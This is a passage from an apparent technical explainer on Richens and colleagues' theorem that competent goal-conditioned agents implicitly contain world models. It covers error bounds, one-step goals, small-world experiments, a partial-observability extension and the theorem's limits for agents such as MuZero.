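| 2,001 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.05 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must reveal the transitions accurately if it maintains that rate on very deep goals. This is because, at that depth, one of the two bets is much more likely to succeed than the other for nearly every $k$.

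The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is also about 0.01, so the agent's choices may be consistent with a model in which the event never happens. If the event is a disaster, that error could matter a lot for a new goal.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices on all such goals put no limits on any transition probability. If every action in a state had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were, so an observer who sees only the choices can never rule out that kind of world.

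This limit applies to what we can infer from an agent's choices, but not from its values. If an agent also reported its expected reward for the goal "be in state $j$ at the next step", that number would be the transition probability. One-step goals can therefore fully determine a model trained to predict values, even though a one-step agent's choices determine nothing about the transition probabilities.

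### Tests on small random worlds

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery of transitions in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. To recover the transitions, they used simpler bets between two unbroken runs of outcomes.

Such bets can narrow a transition's probability to a small range. Suppose the probability is 0.2. One success (0.20) is then slightly less likely than seven failures in a row (0.21), but more likely than eight (0.17). If a perfect agent bets on the failures when there are seven and on the success when there are eight, the probability must lie between 0.188 and 0.204.

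At a goal depth of 10, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.066 for those trained on 10,000. At a depth of 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. Nearly all of the improvement came by a depth of 100. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

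These agents already had a learned transition model and planned with it, although the recovery method used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover such a model from behaviour, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one. The error remaining at great depths probably came from the agents' own models, which they had learned from limited data.

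### What these results assume about the agent

Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes an agent that is competent at many unusual goals. The proof needs a set of bets for every transition, and a world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. An ordinary MuZero agent has one reward function and can't take such goals as input, so the theorem doesn't let us infer from its skill at Go or Breakout that its model is right about the moves it never makes.

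Full observation is another strong assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) partly relaxes it, extending the result to agents that see only part of the state and randomize their choices. Agents that randomize must have $\delta$ below ½, because an agent could reach half the best success rate by tossing a coin for every bet. The paper also shows that, for deterministic agents, goals offering just two sequences are enough, which greatly reduces the range of goals the agent must be competent at.

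The extension to partial observation is less useful than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true states. In a world where all states look the same, the agent would have to succeed at goals such as "reach state 3" without being able to tell whether it had. It could do so by making the right first bet and then moving at random, since the goals have no time limit. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent in that world would need no knowledge of the transitions. A penalty for delay might also make the result false. Both points apply to agents such as MuZero, which receive observations and usually discount later rewards.

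Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that the model an observer recovers from an agent's choices may not be the one the agent plans with. An agent with a stored list of the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without planning. MuZero chooses actions using its dynamics function, value network and policy prior together, and He and colleagues found that in Breakout the prior alone did better than a search that used the learned model without the value network. A model recovered from such an agent's choices could be right about an action that the agent's dynamics function gets wrong. A designer has to query the dynamics function directly to find out what it predicts for that action.

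Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem that recovers the agent's own model, even if that model is inaccurate. This version requires the agent's choices to be nearly optimal according to its own model for every goal up to the given depth. A search that never evaluates an unfamiliar action may not meet this condition, because the agent could fail to choose that action even when it is the best one according to the model.
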